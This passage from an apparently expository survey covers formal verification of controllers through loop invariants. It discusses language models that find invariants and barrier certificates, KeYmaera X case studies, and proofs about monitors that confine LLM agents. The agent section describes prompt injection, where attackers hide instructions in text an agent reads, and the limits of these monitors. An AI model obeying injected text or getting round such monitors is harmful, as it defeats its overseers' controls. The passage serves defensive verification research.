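The same paper reports correct invariants for every program in its own test set, which includes arrays and nested loops, but states that these sets are not directly comparable. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025), showing the models a few solved examples raised their success rate to 76%, but they often needed many samples to produce a correct invariant.

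The near-perfect scores come from small programs that researchers have reused many times. The 133 Code2Inv problems reappear among the 520 in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026). *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) builds its main test set around 313 programs that two earlier tools had also used, all with linear properties. Models may have seen solutions to such problems during training.

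A high score also doesn't show that the language model was needed, since the verifier might have solved the problems alone. *Quokka* (2025) addresses both concerns. Its 866 problems include multiple loops, functions and pointers, and it counts the problems that the verifier solves only with a model's help.

*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) addresses protocols in which many computers exchange messages, and it uses the language model for a narrower task. A conventional algorithm, IC3, builds the invariant piece by piece from conditions that rule out bad states, and the model proposes those conditions. A separate prover then confirmed that the resulting invariants hold for any number of computers.

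### Language models on physical systems

A model's success at finding invariants for program loops over integers is weak evidence that it can find them for hybrid systems. Such loops have no differential equations, and models' training data contains far more software than hybrid systems.

BarrierBench contains 100 dynamical systems with one to eight dimensions. A language model proposes a barrier certificate for each system, and for 68 of them it must also propose a controller. A program tests each candidate on 5,000 sampled states, which eliminates many bad ones with little computation, and a solver then tries to prove that the remaining candidates are valid. If a check fails, the model receives the violated conditions and counterexamples and generates another candidate. It also receives a similar problem that the pipeline has already solved, when there is one.

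One of the solved systems has four dimensions and settles at the point (4.5, 1.5, 0, 0). The certificate is

`(x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25`

which describes a ball of radius 5 around that point. The system starts inside the ball and always moves closer to the centre, and the unsafe states lie outside. A control engineer would probably have tried the same thing first.

Cao and colleagues built a harder test from 80 systems in the literature and 25 extended or new ones, with problems about stability as well as safety. If their solvers can't settle an obligation within 30 seconds, a language model writes a proof in Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant. The model may write only the body of the proof, so it can't change the statement being proved, and the system rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms.

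In one example, the system starts within 0.6 units of the origin and must stay out of a disc centred at (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and an invariant, the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Solvers proved three of the four proof obligations. The fourth contained a cosine, and the only applicable solver timed out. The model then tried to prove it in Lean. Its first two attempts failed because of a wrong lemma name and a mismatched argument, and its third succeeded.

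| Test | Solved in one attempt | Solved by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Taheri and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Cao and colleagues | 63 of 105 | 81 of 105 |

Even Claude Sonnet 4 designed valid certificates on its own 41 times, so Taheri and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the first column that language models cannot do this. The ten systems they left unsolved mostly combined trigonometric and exponential terms in complicated ways. Within a year, Cao and colleagues had solved eight of them.

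Cao and colleagues used a language model to prove 40 systems safe, out of 51 that at least one of five earlier tools could handle. The earlier tools together reported proofs for 19, of which 11 passed a strict check. They also solved two systems that the language model missed.

Some of these problems are easier than they sound. In one BarrierBench example, the controller can push on all four variables with unlimited force, so it can drive the system straight back to the centre. Cao and colleagues limit the control force in some of their systems, but they accept any valid invariant region, however small. Their success rate therefore doesn't show whether a plant could do useful work inside the region.

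### Five proofs in KeYmaera X

The strongest results on control loops come from *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, by Kabra, Laurent and colleagues. They chose five problems that KeYmaera X could not prove automatically: a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, a nuclear plant's coolant system, an electrical oscillator and a predator-prey population. GPT-5 writes a proof script, including the loop invariant, and KeYmaera X runs it. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong before trying again.

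This procedure proved all five. When GPT-5 received the full record of its earlier attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. Each problem had a budget of $24 and eight runs.

In the population problem, a forest department must keep both species above a minimum for ever. It can add animals but not remove them, and an opponent decides how long it must wait between visits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the minimums are 60 prey and 10 predators, and that the populations stay constant at exactly 100 and 20. GPT-5's invariant then amounts to

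`60 ≤ prey ≤ 100  and  10 ≤ predators ≤ 20`

On each visit, the department tops up the two species to 100 and 20. Nothing changes until the next visit, however long that takes. The invariant is easy to understand, but the script that proves it has 49 lines, some of which introduce the trivial fact 1 = 1 to work around a bug in KeYmaera X.

The strategy depends on hitting the balance point exactly. With 19 predators instead of 20, the prey immediately grow beyond 100, and the department cannot remove them. This invariant then no longer holds, although the populations might well stay safe. The corridor robot's first envelope has the same weakness.

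Kabra and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to find the control envelope itself, along with the starting conditions that make it work. The program works backward through the model, calculating the required condition where it can and asking GPT-5 for a guess at loops and differential equations. If a guess turns out to be wrong, GPT-5 can return to an earlier one and replace it. This produced verified envelopes for four of the five problems, for 70 cents to $5.50 each. The successor to CESAR solved none of them without problem-specific heuristics.

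### Is human insight still required?

A human expert took three days to prove the coolant system by hand. The first successful set of runs with GPT-5 took 47 minutes and cost about seven dollars. The 2021 claim no longer holds for that system or the other four. These are only five problems, and their authors selected them, but the prover's existing automation could not solve any of them. Where the papers name the language models they tested, the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are considerably stronger, so the success rates are better read as minimums.

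Nobody has yet given experts and language models the same control problems under the same time limit, so we don't know how many of Cao and colleagues' 24 unsolved systems a person could prove. HHLPy's developers also failed to find invariants for dozens of problems, so a program's failure does not show that a problem needs a human.

In these tests on physical systems, the controller was always a formula or a rule, never a trained network. This matters less for VerSAILLE, because it takes its invariant from the control envelope, not the network. An envelope that GPT-5 found can work as well as one that a person wrote. If a trained controller doesn't stay within any envelope, the invariant has to fit the network's own behaviour, and these results don't show whether a language model could find such an invariant.

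## What people still have to supply

GPT-5 found an invariant for the predator-prey problem without help, but people had already chosen the equations for the two populations, the minimum for each species and what the forest department may do. Every invariant is tied to a specific loop and excludes a specific set of unsafe states. The prover rejects any wrong invariant a program proposes, but it doesn't check whether a person described the right loop or listed the right unsafe states. If either is wrong, the proof can still succeed without establishing what the person wanted to know.

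### What a proof takes as given

Someone has to choose the unsafe states. In the drug-dosing study, Sirman and colleagues chose only concentrations above a limit, so a device that never gives any drug meets their specification. Their first formal definition of safety is even weaker. Read literally, it only requires that some list of doses would keep the concentration below the limit, and a list of zeros does that whatever doses the controller gives. The theorem they later prove avoids this mistake because it refers to the doses the controller chooses. The theorem prover could not have revealed the mistake, because the weaker statement is also true.

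Someone also has to choose the starting states and the range of inputs. The same study covers patients with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and 7.5 to 20 thousand white blood cells per microlitre. Many healthy adults have fewer than 7.5 thousand, so a patient who recovers can leave the range during treatment. The guarantee then doesn't cover the next dose.

For the plant model, Sirman and colleagues treat the body as a single well-mixed volume. They chose this over more accurate models with several compartments partly because it is easier to verify. In their model the removal rate is proportional to the concentration, so the contributions of separate doses add up exactly. Their formula for the total concentration therefore has no safety margin, although they describe it as an overestimate on the grounds that the body removes the drug faster when there is more of it. People also have to supply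 the model's constants. One of these, the constant that sets how fast the body eliminates the drug, depends on the kidneys, but the proof treats it as fixed for each patient. If the kidneys get worse during treatment, each dose peaks higher and later than it would at the fixed value.

The choice of variables determines which accidents the model can represent. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) mentions a 2002 collision over Überlingen, which happened after an older collision-avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. The paper's model contains a pilot who obeys the system and the positions and speeds of two aircraft. It has no air traffic controller, so it cannot represent that accident.

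People also have to supply limits on disturbances. Daggitt and colleagues took the crosswind car's limits on wind and sensor error from Boyer, Green and Moore. If the wind could shift by 2.25 per time step instead of 1, the network would have no tolerance left and no controller could meet the condition. Only measurements can show whether real wind stays within the limit of 1.

### The slowest climb that obeys the advisory

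Teuber and colleagues took the invariant for their aircraft networks from Jeannin and colleagues, who derived it from the geometry of an encounter between two aircraft. If a pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, they can comply in infinitely many ways, since they may climb faster or accelerate harder at first. Jeannin and colleagues use the slowest compliant climb, in which the aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, the least the model allows, until it reaches exactly 1,500 feet per minute, and then holds that rate.

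Every other flight that obeys the advisory stays on or above this *nominal trajectory*. So if the other aircraft, the intruder, is far enough below the nominal trajectory, it is far enough below all the other flights too. Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder and h its height relative to the pilot's aircraft, both in feet. The advisory is safe if

`for every point (rₙ, hₙ) on the nominal trajectory:  |r − rₙ| > 500  or  h − hₙ < −100`

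where rₙ is the horizontal distance by which the two aircraft have closed and hₙ is the height the pilot has gained. The numbers 500 and 100 come from the definition of a near mid-air collision.

For example, suppose both aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other head-on at 800 feet per second. The climbing aircraft needs about 3.1 seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and gains 39 feet in that time. It is 100 feet above the intruder after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 4,940 feet away when the pilot receives it.

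The condition is also inductive. After a second of compliant flight, the aircraft is at least as high as on the nominal trajectory and is climbing at least as fast. A new nominal trajectory from its current position therefore stays on or above the rest of the old one, and the intruder is still safely below.

In this form the condition refers to infinitely many points, which makes it slow to evaluate. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a formula with six cases, depending on which edge or corner of the forbidden zone comes closest to the intruder, and proved in KeYmaera X that it is equivalent to the original condition. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* aims to generate such formulas automatically, but a person still has to supply the shape of the zone and the trajectory.

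The calculation above and the theorem that Teuber and colleagues used both assume that the pilot reacts at once. Jeannin and colleagues also proved a version in which the pilot may take 5 seconds to respond and may meanwhile accelerate in the wrong direction at up to half of gravity. In the worst case, the aircraft is descending at 80 feet per second when the pilot begins to comply. Under this more cautious assumption, the intruder in the same head-on encounter has to be about 36,000 feet away instead of 4,940, roughly seven times as far.

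When Jeannin and colleagues presented their initial results to the designers of ACAS X, the designers found the conditions too restrictive. ACAS X can issue a stronger advisory later, so it often starts with a mild one, such as "do not climb", which may prevent a collision only for the next few seconds. The original condition classed such advisories as unsafe. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. They also had to assume a limit on how fast a pilot following an advisory climbs, because a later advisory may reverse the direction, and whether the reversal works depends on how high the aircraft has climbed by then. The original proof was correct, but people who knew how pilots use the system had to recognize that the certified region was too small.

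Each revision of a model normally requires a new proof. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, reduce this work by proving that the revised program refines the old one, so that the old safety proof carries over. They also show that small changes can be risky. Suppose an engineer inserts a test that an otherwise unused variable x is 0, followed by an assignment that sets x to 1. If x starts at 0, this is harmless outside a loop, but inside a loop the test fails on the second pass, and the model discards every run that gets that far. A safety proof for the revised loop would then be vacuous after the first pass.

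### Who supplied what

| Case study | Invariant | Plant model | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories | Jeannin and colleagues, from a geometric argument | Jeannin and colleagues | Definition of a near mid-air collision used for ACAS X |
| Cruise control | Teuber and colleagues, for their KeYmaera X proof | Teuber and colleagues, based on a common benchmark | No collision with the car in front |
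| Crosswind car | Daggitt and colleagues, from a proof by induction | Boyer, Green and Moore | Boyer, Green and Moore: stay on the road |
| Drug dosing | Sirman and colleagues: the safety limit itself | Standard one-compartment model, chosen by Sirman and colleagues | Toxicity limit and patient ranges, set by Sirman and colleagues |
| Highway driving | Prebet and colleagues | Written specification from the organisers of the challenge | No collision, from the same organisers |
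| 45 systems of October 2026 | A trained invertible network, checked by α,β-CROWN | Gymnasium, a public collection of control problems, and Yang and colleagues | No unsafe states; experts chose a preferred centre and size |

The 45 systems are the only ones in the table for which a machine found the invariant, and the only ones without any unsafe states. Even for these systems, people specified what counted as a useful result. For the pendulum, the experts working with Song and colleagues asked for a region extending 0.3 radians and 1.5 radians per second to either side of rest.

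Machines have done more of the steps in other studies. GPT-5 found both the starting conditions and the control envelopes for four of Kabra and colleagues' problems. Ye and colleagues used neural networks as plant models, and Feng and colleagues' shield estimated the slope of a track while the train was running. Machines have therefore supplied an invariant, an envelope, a starting condition, a model of the plant's motion and the value of a constant, each at least once.

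In these studies, people decided which outcomes count as unsafe, which quantities belong in the state, how strong a disturbance to allow for, and whether the certified region was large enough. A current language model could draft answers to all four questions, but no prover can reject a bad answer. Engineers can compare a plant model with measurements and check that a specification excludes known accidents. These tests find some mistakes but don't prove that none are left.

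### When the controller sees only images

Some controllers receive a camera image instead of a distance and a speed. The invariant for the braking car can stay the same, because the car has a gap and a speed whether or not anything measures them directly, but people still have to describe the images. Daggitt and colleagues write a controlled system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is a model of the world. For a camera-based car, W has to include everything that affects the picture.

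To prove that a network tolerates sensor errors, the verifier has to check its output for every reading the sensor may give in each state. For a distance sensor, these readings form an interval. For a camera, nobody has a formula for the set of readings, which includes every possible picture of an obstacle 19 metres away, in rain, against low sun or through a dirty lens.

An engineer can train a second network to generate images from states, then verify the generator and the controller together. The guarantee covers only the images the generator can produce, and real photographs may differ from them.

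Another approach is to split the controller in two. One network estimates the gap from the image, and a controller with a safety proof acts on the estimate. If the estimate is never off by more than 2 metres, the car from the earlier examples can keep 2 metres more room. At 10 metres per second, it accelerates only if the estimate is at least 27.4 metres instead of 25.4. The proof for the loop then works as before. But the 2-metre limit is now an assumption about the image network, and the evidence for it comes from testing. If the network overlooks a pedestrian, its error is far larger than 2 metres.

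### Agents that act through software

An AI agent that writes code or answers email is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. Its loop is easy to identify. The model reads its context and proposes an action, other software carries out the action, and the result enters the context for the next pass. But no differential equation describes what the action does to the world.

The state is harder to define. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), it includes the agent's position in its plan, its memory and the untrusted text the language model has read in the current session. A step may be a trusted input, an untrusted read, a request, an internal step or the start of a new session. An invariant over such a state cannot easily refer to the model's intent, because nobody knows how to express intent as a formula. Researchers in 2026 instead proved conditions on the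 records that a monitor keeps about the agent.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the computer's files, observes its effects, and makes them permanent only if a written policy allows them. Every file has a label, such as public, sensitive or secret, and the agent's context takes on the highest label of anything it has read. Labels also follow data when it is copied, so if the agent copies a sensitive file into a public report, the report becomes sensitive and the policy blocks an upload that it would have allowed before.

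One of Tether's conditions is that nothing secret ever enters the agent's context. The three proof obligations are short. The condition holds at the start because the agent has read nothing. Every pass through the loop preserves it because only two kinds of action bring data into the context, reading from a file and receiving from the network, and the policy forbids both if the data is secret. The third obligation, that the condition implies safety, is immediate because the condition is itself the safety property. Tether's proofs, written in the theorem prover Lean, hold for any number of actions.

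The theorem is about a policy and a set of labels. The language model may propose any action, just as a network behind a shield may. The translation of a command's observed effects into actions such as "copy" or "upload" corresponds to a plant model. Sistla and colleagues did not prove this translation correct, but they tested it on randomly generated sequences of file operations. If a program reads one file and then writes another, the system cautiously assumes that data has moved between them. In trials on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could fully trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs it could trace. People still have to label the files. An agent can also do harm without breaking any rule about data, for example by writing a program that gives wrong answers.

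Other recent proofs have a similar structure. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses induction on the number of steps to show that the system always satisfies a fixed set of security conditions, provided every action passes through the monitor. *Trident* (2026) proves that the tool calls available to the agent always stay within a root policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the tools' descriptions are accurate and that attackers cannot interfere with the channel through which people give approval.

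*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) deals with attackers who hide instructions in the text an agent reads. Its machine-checked proof compares the agent with a reference agent that only follows the plan. At every step, the proof maintains the condition that if untrusted text has entered the agent's context, the monitor is in a mode that denies the requests an attacker could inject. This inductive condition links the agent's state to the monitor's, just as an invariant for a car might link its speed to its distance from an obstacle.

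Another approach is to make assumptions about the language model itself. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow as a graph of steps, each with a condition that must hold before it and another that should hold after it. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish whatever later steps need. The proof assumes that if a step's first condition holds, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the second, not that it always will. A workflow that passes is therefore logically consistent, but a run may still fail, and a separate check looks for the failed step afterwards. In the paper's experiments, workflows that passed did about 12% better on average than those that failed, so the Lean check is useful for finding badly designed workflows.

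*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that the classical method does not carry over directly to agents because people instruct them in ordinary language, and the same instruction can lead to different behaviour each time. Its framework replaces guaranteed conditions with probabilistic ones, which is a serious loss for unbounded operation. If each step independently preserves a condition with a probability of 99.9%, the probability that the condition still holds is only 37% after 1,000 steps and almost zero after 10,000. An ordinary invariant holds for any number of steps because each step preserves it with certainty.

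The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) raises two further questions about such methods. One is how faithfully a formula captures a rule written in ordinary language, since a later proof can be no better than the translation. The other is whether blocking unsafe actions one by one makes the result of the whole task safe. For example, if a monitor allows the first of two linked payments and blocks the second, each decision may follow the policy while the accounts no longer balance.

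Some language-model agents have a plant. *ConfGuard* (2026) monitors agents that plan machine maintenance, and accepts a tool call only if its values are physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. The methods for cars and aircraft are much easier to apply to such an agent than to one that writes email.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes model-based guarantees as a general approach to AI safety. A guaranteed safe system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the proof for the braking car, these three parts are the plant model, the condition that the car does not pass the obstacle, and KeYmaera X. The proposal is broader than invariant proofs, because the guarantee may also be an upper limit on the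 probability of a violation, and the verifier may use several world models or a probability distribution over them.

Such guarantees are useful because tests miss rare failures. The airship and the first highway network both completed long test runs without a crash, yet verification found unsafe actions in both. A more capable system can also do things that nobody thought to test. A proof also makes its assumptions explicit, so if a proved system fails, engineers know that either an assumption was false or one of their tools has a bug.

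The main objection is that nobody can build an accurate enough world model. The case studies give this objection some support. Even for cars in a single lane, "brake" meant different things in the simulator and the written specification. An agent that negotiates contracts acts mainly on people, whose reactions are far harder to predict than a car's.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model does not have to be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. It should cover every effect that matters for the specification and, where possible, allow for more than can really happen. The successful proofs use models of this kind. The braking car's model includes limits on acceleration but leaves out the engine and tyres. Jeannin and colleagues allow every flight that obeys the advisory instead of predicting what the pilot will do.

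The reply works as long as the extra possibilities are not too harmful. Allowing for a slow pilot multiplied the required distance by seven, and an aircraft may still have that much room. If a model allows people to react to an email in any way, some of those reactions are disastrous, so the only provably safe agent sends no email. To prove that an agent can send email safely, someone has to rule out the disastrous reactions, which requires the knowledge of human behaviour that is missing, according to the objection.

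Another reply is to monitor the world model during operation, as Fulton and Platzer's model monitor allows, and fall back to a cautious mode when the model's predictions fail. This helps only if the first wrong prediction is harmless.

A designer can also choose specifications that need only a small model of the world. A proof that a secret file never enters an agent's context needs a model of files and network connections, but not of people. The objection has little force against guarantees like this, which include all the 2026 proofs about monitored agents. It is much stronger against a guarantee that an agent will do no serious harm of any sort. Even a perfect world model would not be enough for that guarantee, because someone would first have to define serious harm in terms that a verifier can check, and none of these papers attempts to.
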